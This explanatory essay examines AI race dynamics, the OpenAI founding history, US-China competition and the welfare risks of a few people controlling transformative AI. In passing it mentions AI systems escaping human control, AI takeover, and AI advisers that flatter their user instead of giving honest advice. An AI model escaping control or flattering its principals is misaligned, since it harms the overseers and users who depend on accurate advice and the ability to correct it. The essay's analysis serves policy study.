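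### A model of hostile teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain how hostility could make a race more dangerous. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

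The number μ determines how much a team's capability matters. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that a team gains little by cutting precautions, but when it is small, the most reckless team tends to win.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

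Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

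se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the risk is 50%, and halving the enmity removes it. With five teams, the same change only reduces the risk from 80% to 60%.

Now suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up would have to reduce its own to s − Δ to overtake. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ = 1, and includes a third case in which each team knows only its own capability.

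| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Fewer teams usually means less risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

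The model assumes that all teams are equally hostile, that precautions always cost speed, and that only the first AI matters. Teams choose their safety level once, and no regulator or customer punishes them for choosing a low one. Nobody knows the real values of μ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also treats enmity as a fixed input, so it can't show whether stories about enemies increase enmity.

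If stories about enemies increase enmity between rivals, the risk goes up. A story could also increase the risk by making a rival look closer than it is. With enmity at its maximum (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.2, it will choose 0.2.

### How fear of one controller produced more competitors

According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. Google already owned DeepMind, an AI lab led by Demis Hassabis. OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk writing in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme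 mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

Much of this correspondence is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at almost all mental work. By early 2017 the founders thought that building it would take billions of dollars of computing power, according to a timeline OpenAI later published. In July 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that the hardware might cost less than $10 billion in total. Anthropic has since raised eight times that in one share offering. The nonprofit could not raise anything close to $10 billion. By OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), Musk gave it under $45 million, and its other donors together gave a little over twice that.

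The founders therefore discussed a new structure and who would be in charge. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another co-founder, Greg Brockman. They warned Musk that the proposed terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). They also reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (quoted in Futurism, *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*), and said he feared that Hassabis could create one. Musk replied that this was the final straw and that they should either leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

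Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Researchers alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's progress later left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2023 Musk founded xAI, after telling Fox News that he wanted to offer an alternative to OpenAI and Google. OpenAI complained that he had "started a competitor, and then sued us".

Three of the five best-known American developers thus exist partly because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead. In the model, with μ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capabilities, going from one team to four raises the risk of disaster from zero to 75%. But the new companies also made it less likely that one person would control AI, as their founders said they wanted. A cautious newcomer might also persuade the others to be more careful, a possibility the model leaves out.

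The emails are better evidence of motive than public speeches, because the founders wrote them privately, years before Musk and OpenAI went to court. But the emails came out during that lawsuit, and OpenAI chose which ones to put on its own website. Money and ambition could also explain much of the founders' behaviour, and Meta entered the field without any comparable story about a dictator. Fear may therefore have influenced who founded which company more than it influenced whether Google would face competition at all.

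### The race with China

In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how American technology companies used the fear of losing to China. This table is based on a summary of the research that one of the four published in *Transformer*.

| Who | When | What they wanted because of China |
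|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2017 | Billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2018 | Room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| A federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | 2021 | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment |
| A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Defeat of a Californian bill that required safety tests |
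| OpenAI | 2025 | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |
| Dario Amodei | 2024 and after | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 | 2025 | Wide use of American technology abroad, with Chinese AI running on American chips |

Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a huge secret AGI project. One of them later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch. Politicians of both parties now also present AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who both told a hearing that America must beat China.

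Amodei and Sacks reach opposite conclusions about chip exports, partly because they define winning differently. Amodei worries that whoever builds powerful AI first will gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Sacks thinks the winner is the country whose technology the world uses. Both positions also serve commercial interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. The AI Now Institute says the arms-race framing helps American AI firms win government support. People who profit from these beliefs may still hold them sincerely.

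In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies are racing to build AGI and China isn't. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes the real race as one between mostly American firms. China's main AI strategy focuses on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI. Its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, but cautiously. The state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as Transformer points out, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised only around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

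Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, though, and the heads of several Chinese developers say they want to build AGI. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to the Epoch AI figures in an earlier section. There is therefore good public evidence that Chinese developers could catch up, but not that the Chinese state is determined to reach superintelligence first.

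There is some direct evidence that stories about enemies make cooperation harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. In Washington, conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists and calling for international cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that the aggressive American approach undermines work on a global safety framework.

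### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It would have let developers voluntarily give security agencies access to their strongest models up to 90 days before release, and the draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump explained that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

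David Sacks had called Trump that morning. Earlier in the week, Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the executive order, but he now warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

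The race narrative may have helped block this safety measure, but only for 12 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump issued a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main difference was that the period of early access was now 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The competition with China had hardly changed in that time, so it can't by itself explain why Trump refused the first order and signed the second. One source told reporters that he hates regulation. The lobbying may have shortened the review period, and China may have been the most respectable reason available for refusing the first order.

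The argument also seems to persuade officials more than it does voters. In a poll Kahn cites, 79% of Republicans wanted the government to test AI models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

### Do the stories cause the racing?

Most of the evidence about China shows only that the narrative and the racing occur together. Companies that want less regulation talk about China, but they would want less regulation anyway. Altman's 2015 email is stronger evidence that the narrative contributes to racing, because he gave the prospect of Google's success as a reason to start something new.

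A better test would be what people do when they learn that a feared opponent was far behind all along. This happened at least twice in the history of nuclear weapons.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb, helped write a letter warning President Roosevelt. Albert Einstein signed it, and the American bomb project eventually followed. Germany had abandoned any serious attempt to build a bomb by 1942. American investigators discovered this in late 1944, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned because the original reason for the project was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, including Szilard, who petitioned the president in July 1945 to restrict the bomb's use against Japan.

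The second case is the "missile gap", the belief among many American officials in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the time, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the head of America's strategic bombers put the Soviet total at 1,000 in 1961. Ellsberg writes that the true number was four. An official estimate that September was 10 to 25. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

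In both cases a false belief helped to start or expand a weapons programme, and correcting the belief did not stop it. By then the programmes had budgets, staff and new purposes. If AI is similar, race narratives matter most early, when people decide whether to found a company or launch a national project. Correcting them in 2026 would not remove the data centres or the shareholders who expect a return. Two cases are thin evidence, however, and in both the United States still had a rival. It was at war with Japan in 1944, and the Soviet Union later built a very large missile force.

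### The case for winning

Some people accept that racing is dangerous but think losing would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage. He feared that the Chinese Communist Party could make its rule permanent if it built superintelligence first. The worry is reasonable, because the party could use machines in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders.

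Aschenbrenner also thinks a large lead would make AI safer. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, can spend six months on safety and stay in front. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei similarly proposed that year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that a coalition of democracies advance quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would share the economic benefits with countries that adopted democracy and face the others with a superior military.

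Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports the argument for a safe lead. When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, so doubling the lead doubles the safety level until it reaches 1. But this holds only if the lead comes from capability. Export controls would widen that lead by slowing the rival, whereas removing safety rules to go faster would reduce the safety that the lead was meant to provide. The argument therefore supports the export controls Amodei advocates much better than it supports deregulation.

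High enmity may also be justified. If a rival's victory would mean permanent dictatorship, a value of e close to 1 is accurate, and nobody should talk the racers out of it. But a disaster would also kill people in countries such as Brazil and Kenya, many of whom may care less than the racers do about whether America or China wins. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 would cut the risk of disaster from 50% to zero.

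### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even a country that cares only about itself should not race. It presents the case for racing as a table of payoffs, then revises the table in two steps. The table shows the payoffs to one of two countries, and only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| What happens | Case for racing | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize |
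|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a country does better by racing whatever the other country does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

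The first revision adds the dangers of a race. For instance, AI systems could escape human control, or a country about to lose might start a war. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of systems before the next. Many safety tests are also useless unless the developer is willing to stop when a model fails them, and a developer in a race may not be willing.

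The second revision reduces the value of winning. Racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner can dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would allow that, and a large one is hard to keep. Spies could steal the leading model, since no major AI company can currently protect itself against the best-equipped states. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb data centres.

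After both revisions, a country that is certain its rival will hold back does equally well whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country does better by racing too (1 instead of 0). By these numbers, a country with even slight doubts about its rival should race, so the payoffs alone do not support the conclusion.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on their other arguments. They argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so the claim that a race is inevitable could be self-fulfilling. They also expect cooperation to bring further benefits, such as joint safety research. Suppose these benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, and the rival races with probability p whatever one does. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − p) and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better as long as p is below 50%. This makes it very important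 to know what the rival is doing, and both inspections and penalties for cheating could reduce p.

Another proposal, from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but worry that it might lead to nuclear war. Schmidt chaired the commission that warned about China in 2021, and in January 2025 Wang took out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". The three authors now warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems unacceptable. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which in the model would mean an enmity of at least 1.

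Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to Aschenbrenner in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They point out that the United States might lose the race, or provoke a war by seeming about to win it. His plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Even if America won, they add, its monopoly could empower a dictator at home. This last point is especially relevant to concentrated control, because policies that help America's leading developer beat China also make that developer harder for Americans to restrain.

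One proposal is for countries to share what they learn about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too. A government could use safety research from a rival without having to trust the rival's intentions. But some research on controlling AI also makes it more useful, so sharing it could help the rival catch up.

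Rendall and colleagues' argument is weaker against someone convinced that China will race regardless. They answer that China doesn't appear to be racing yet, but this could change. The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which is odd if it believes China must not win.

### Rivals who partly agreed in 2026

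Even strong enmity does not always prevent rivals from agreeing, as the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have shown. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on developers to coordinate the pace of progress and on governments to cooperate globally. He also committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

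The race with China remained an argument against slowing down even after several of those competing had said they wanted to slow down. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In August he had published an essay that favoured speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Trump also played down the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that America is leading China and will continue to do so.

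The enmity model helps explain why rivals who dislike each other might still want a deal. Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If they race, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each could expect 0.5, even though each still regards the other's success as a disaster. The payoff is higher because each team is as likely to win as before, but the winner no longer risks causing a disaster itself.

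But each team would be tempted to cheat. A team that secretly lowered its safety level to about 0.82 could expect a payoff of 0.54, while the honest team's payoff would fall to 0.33. Friendly statements do little to remove that temptation, because a team that planned to cheat would make them too. Outside evaluators could help if they can tell how careful each company really is. Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September that provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

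Amodei and Altman made their statements while their companies were competing for customers and investors. If a leading developer delayed a profitable model because a rival had promised to do the same, that would be stronger evidence of cooperation. A company that delays a model because of its own safety problems, as Zuckerberg says Meta did, may be acting responsibly, but it isn't cooperating with its rivals.

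The American and Chinese governments have also begun to talk about AI. In spring 2026, Transformer mentioned reports that they were considering official discussions. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They planned to hold their next exchange by November. A few days after the announcement, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

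The two governments can hold talks of this kind without trusting each other or ceasing to compete. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after they had nearly gone to war over Cuba, and both kept building missiles. Although an incident channel would not slow AI development, it could let each side ask about an alarming report before acting on it, which Szilard had no way of doing in 1939.

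## What narrow control would do to people's welfare

How much people would lose if a few others controlled transformative AI depends partly on how those few behaved and on what makes a life go well, which philosophers have never agreed on. OpenAI's founders feared an "AGI dictatorship" because they assumed everyone else would be worse off under one. But people without power are not always badly off. Citizens of a generous oil state, for example, can live comfortably with no say in how their rulers spend the money.

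### Five kinds of loss

Poverty is bad on almost any moral view. If machines do most of the work and a few people control the machines, everyone else depends on what those few give them. But a small payment from a vastly richer economy could leave the world's poorest people better off than they have ever been. Over 800 million people already live on less than $3 a day, according to 80,000 Hours.

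Abuse is a separate danger, because rulers can torture or kill people in a rich country as well as in a poor one. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. She thinks concentrated control of AI could lead to something similar if cruel or very selfish people seize power, or if people who start with good intentions stop caring about others once they can safely ignore them. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's happiness, could in principle excuse an atrocity that benefited enough people, but someone who believes in inviolable rights could not.

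People could also be rich and safe but have no say in the rules they live under. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can interfere whenever he likes. On this view, narrow control harms people from the first day, however well the controllers behave. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, would count the loss only if it made people unhappy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) ranks permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilization, even though people might survive and prosper under it. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, so most of humanity would mainly lose the chance of gaining a say in the future.

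People could also lose variety in how they live. If a handful of people decide what AI builds and permits, their tastes and religion (or lack of one) could shape how everybody lives. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people find out how to live well partly by watching others try things they would never try themselves. Others value variety for its own sake. Someone who is sure that one way of life is best will see no loss if the controllers choose it.

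Finally, the controllers could make a moral mistake that nobody could later correct. Most Romans saw nothing wrong with owning slaves. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. How much this matters depends mainly on how much future people count. If they count as much as the living, a permanent mistake could outweigh all the other losses, because far more people may live in the future than are alive today.

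Hadshar gives a fair bit of weight to the common-sense judgement that handing the future to a few people is wrong. She calls the more specific arguments brittle.

### An illustration: five percent of a hundredfold economy

Suppose AI raises output a hundredfold while the population stays the same. The controllers pass on 5% of the new output to everyone else, who used to receive nearly all of the old output. That 5% is five times the old output, so everyone else is now about five times richer on average.

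Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling a person's income does equal good whether they start out rich or poor. If f is the fraction of output passed on, and everybody gets the same amount, the gain per person is

gain = ln(100f)

| Fraction passed on | Income, as a multiple of before | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 |
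| 5% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 20 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 3.9 |
| 100% (equal sharing) | 100 | 4.6 |

If people get 5% of the output, their welfare rises about 35% as much as it would under equal sharing. That figure is higher if extra money matters even less to people who are already comfortable. With a utility of 1 − 1/x, where x is the income multiple, the gain is 0.8, compared with 0.99 under equal sharing. So someone who cares only about material welfare may find a world with this 5% share tolerable, and far better than today's.

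That conclusion is fragile, partly because an average gain can hide large losses. If half of the people received 9.9 times their old income and the other half a tenth of it, incomes would still grow fivefold on average, but the average gain in welfare, measured as the log of income, would be about zero.

The gain also lasts only as long as the controllers allow it, and unlike an employer who stops paying wages, they lose nothing by stopping the payments. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that they permanently cut everyone's income to a tenth of what it was before AI. The gain is 1.6 before the cut and −2.3 after it. After about 26 years, the chance that they have not yet made the cut falls below 59%, and the expected gain turns negative.

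### How people fare under rulers they cannot remove

Nobody can study life under the controllers of transformative AI, so the nearest evidence comes from comparing democracies with autocracies. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Dictatorships often fall during recessions, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of democracy. The researchers therefore compared countries that became democratic with countries that had grown at similar rates beforehand but stayed autocratic. The new democracies were about 20% richer per person after 25 years than they would otherwise have been.

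The method cannot account for every other difference between the countries, and 20% over 25 years is only about 0.7% a year. The result may also be a poor guide to an AI economy. Democracies may grow faster partly because they educate their people and keep them healthy, but machines could produce most of the output whether or not people were educated and healthy.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who had died in office from illness or accidents since the Second World War. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a consistent change in growth afterwards suggests that the leader had made a difference. Growth changed noticeably when autocrats died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but Jones and Olken detected no effect when democratic leaders died. This evidence applies to AI founders better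 than the rest because it concerns leaders whom nobody could restrain. It suggests that under such leaders, whether people end up better or worse off depends on one person's abilities and character.

The evidence on whether democracy reduces child deaths is mixed. Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) used surveys from 28 African countries to compare babies born to the same mothers before and after their countries became democratic. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12% of the average rate. Comparing siblings rules out differences between families, but not all the other changes in those countries at the time. In *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), Michael Ross noted that earlier research had tended to leave out autocracies with good health records, because they published little data. Once he filled the gaps and allowed for lasting differences between countries, he found that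 democracy had little or no effect on child deaths.

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has ever had a major famine. He argued that rulers never go hungry themselves, so they act quickly only if they fear newspapers and voters. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people, while India, which was also very poor, had elections and no comparable famine. This is only a historical pattern, and poverty and war also help explain where famines happen. Voters also punish a visible disaster much more reliably than chronic neglect. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that India's everyday death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years exceeded the toll of the whole Chinese famine.

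Chinese officials also exaggerated harvests because they were afraid to report bad news. AI that monitored every field would show future controllers the real size of the harvest, but it would not give them a reason to care whether people had enough to eat.

None of this describes the founders of AI companies today. Zuckerberg cannot imprison anyone, and people can stop using Instagram much more easily than they can leave their country. The comparison with autocrats applies only if a founder, or a government allied with one, gains power over people who have nowhere else to go.

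### What power does to people, and who wants it

Samuel Bendahan and three colleagues (2015) tested whether power corrupts by giving some participants the job of dividing real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders who had more followers and more ways to divide the money were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Leaders who had scored well on an honesty test behaved better at first, but the difference faded as the game went on.

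Other famous results in this field have not held up. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to recall having power over someone and others to recall being powerless, then had them all draw the letter E on their own foreheads. Those who recalled having power were almost three times as likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to everyone else. A much larger replication project, *Many Labs 3* (2016), failed to reproduce the effect. Experiments in which people actually have power over money deserve more trust than those in which they only remember having power.

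People who seek power may differ from others before they get it. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die in private and paid them according to what they reported. Those who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. When Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in Denmark, the more honest students were more likely to want them. A likely reason is that corrupt officials can make good money in India but very little in Denmark, so government jobs attract different people.

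The Danish result is mildly reassuring about people who founded AI companies when doing so offered wealth and interesting work, but less so about people who try to take over those companies once they offer control of a country. However, these participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and nobody has run such tests on the people who control AI companies. Those founders have held power for years while journalists and employees watched, which might have made them more careful or just better at appearing careful.

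### Could it turn out well?

Hadshar gives three reasons to think that life under a few controllers might still be all right, though she doesn't find them especially compelling. One is that AI might create so much wealth that most people could live better than the very richest do today, if the controllers allowed it. For example, if the economy grew to a hundred times its old size, the controllers could keep 95% of it and still make everyone else five times richer.

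A controller with limited wants could be generous while giving up little, since one person can enjoy only so much wealth. Anthropic's founders, for example, have already pledged to give away most of theirs. But a controller who wants to settle other planets, or to stay ahead of another controller, can always use more resources, so anything spent on other people would take away from that goal. Even a generous controller would restore only people's income, and those people would still have no say.

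Another reason for optimism, also from Davidson, is that a ruler whose position was completely safe would gain nothing from torturing dissidents or banning newspapers. This is partly right, since governments tend to become more violent when someone challenges them. But as Hadshar acknowledges, spite and fanatical ideology would remain as motives. The Nazis murdered millions of Jews who posed no threat to their rule. The argument also applies only once the ruler is secure and knows it. Until then, while opponents can still win, the ruler has more reason than ever to crush them.

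The last reason is that the controllers might be good people. Perhaps only unusually capable people reach such a position, or perhaps they accept it reluctantly because rivals are racing to build something dangerous. Hadshar adds that if they sincerely wanted to work out what is right, the result could even be more moral reflection than would otherwise happen, though it would draw on a narrow range of experience.

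Some autocrats have governed well, such as Lee Kuan Yew, who helped make Singapore rich while leading it from 1959 to 1990. But he had strong practical reasons to do so, because Singapore needed educated workers and foreign investors. The controllers of transformative AI might have no such reasons. Jones and Olken's research also suggests that for every autocrat who speeds up growth there may be another who slows it down. A benevolent controller would also need honest advice, which is hard to get from people who depend on the controller's favour. AI advisers trained to please their user might not give it either.

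### Why the harm might last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines what has destabilised past regimes, including foreign intervention, the death of leaders, internal rebellion, and changes in technology and society. The Khmer Rouge lost power because Vietnam invaded. Soviet leaders released more than a million prisoners within months of Stalin's death in 1953.

AI could weaken each of these checks. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. If one power dominated the whole world, there would be no foreign army to intervene. A dictator would still die, but AI systems could keep governing according to the dictator's wishes.

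*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a society with AI as capable as people could preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years and build institutions that keep acting on them. Computers can already copy information and correct errors in it almost perfectly. An institution could store copies of its founder's values in many places, so that no local accident would destroy them all. It could also compare working AI systems with fresh copies of the original, or have many systems vote on each important decision.

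Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI system has a 10% chance of drifting away from the founder's values. If 11 systems make decisions by majority vote and drift independently of each other, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 3 in 10,000. But copies of the same system that are exposed to the same events might well drift together, and then voting would give very little protection.

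*AGI and Lock-in* focuses much more on what would be feasible than on what is likely. Stability could also be desirable, because the same methods could protect a democracy or enforce a ban on terrible weapons.

### Reasons to doubt that it would be permanent

The argument for permanence depends on many conditions. Somebody would have to gain uncontested military and economic dominance. They would have to make AI reliably pursue the values they gave it, which nobody yet knows how to do. If they failed at this, AI systems might take over from them, and everyone else would still be powerless. They would also have to want a system that even they could not change later. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that perhaps almost nobody would choose this.

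A small ruling group could also fall out. Each member would have to worry that another might secretly turn the AI systems against the rest. Disputes within ruling groups have led many dictatorships to liberalize, though they have also often left a single dictator in charge.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. People can hand important decisions to AI and still take them back, and concentrated control does not by itself show that a catastrophe will follow or that it will last. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would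 have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That may be a good objection to the claim that such rule would last forever, but it would not comfort the people living under it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in how good they are, to fall by about a third this century. The standard deviation would fall by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Global concentration of power is only one of several possible causes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* also mentions the settlement of space and the first immortal beings.

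Whether such a regime would be permanent matters most to people who give great weight to distant generations. For everyone else, one that lasted 40 years would be bad enough to worry about. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, and tens of millions of people died in the war it started.

### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey on this question. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds of questions about 24 risks from AI.

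One of the risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", described as AI concentrating power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI systems, which leads to greater inequality. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

| Measure | Power centralization | For comparison |
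|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 | 3.49 for the three highest-rated risks |
| Chance of catastrophic harm without new precautions | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1–24.8%) | 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities |
| Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions | 11% | 12% for dangerous AI capabilities |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5% | 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks |

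The 18% includes the chance of harms less severe than dictatorship. Harm could qualify as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, brought about "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", or caused a financial loss of $100 billion, around a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Some experts had ordinary market power in mind. One supported a high rating by pointing out that the ten largest companies make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the scale groups unequal harms together, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths.

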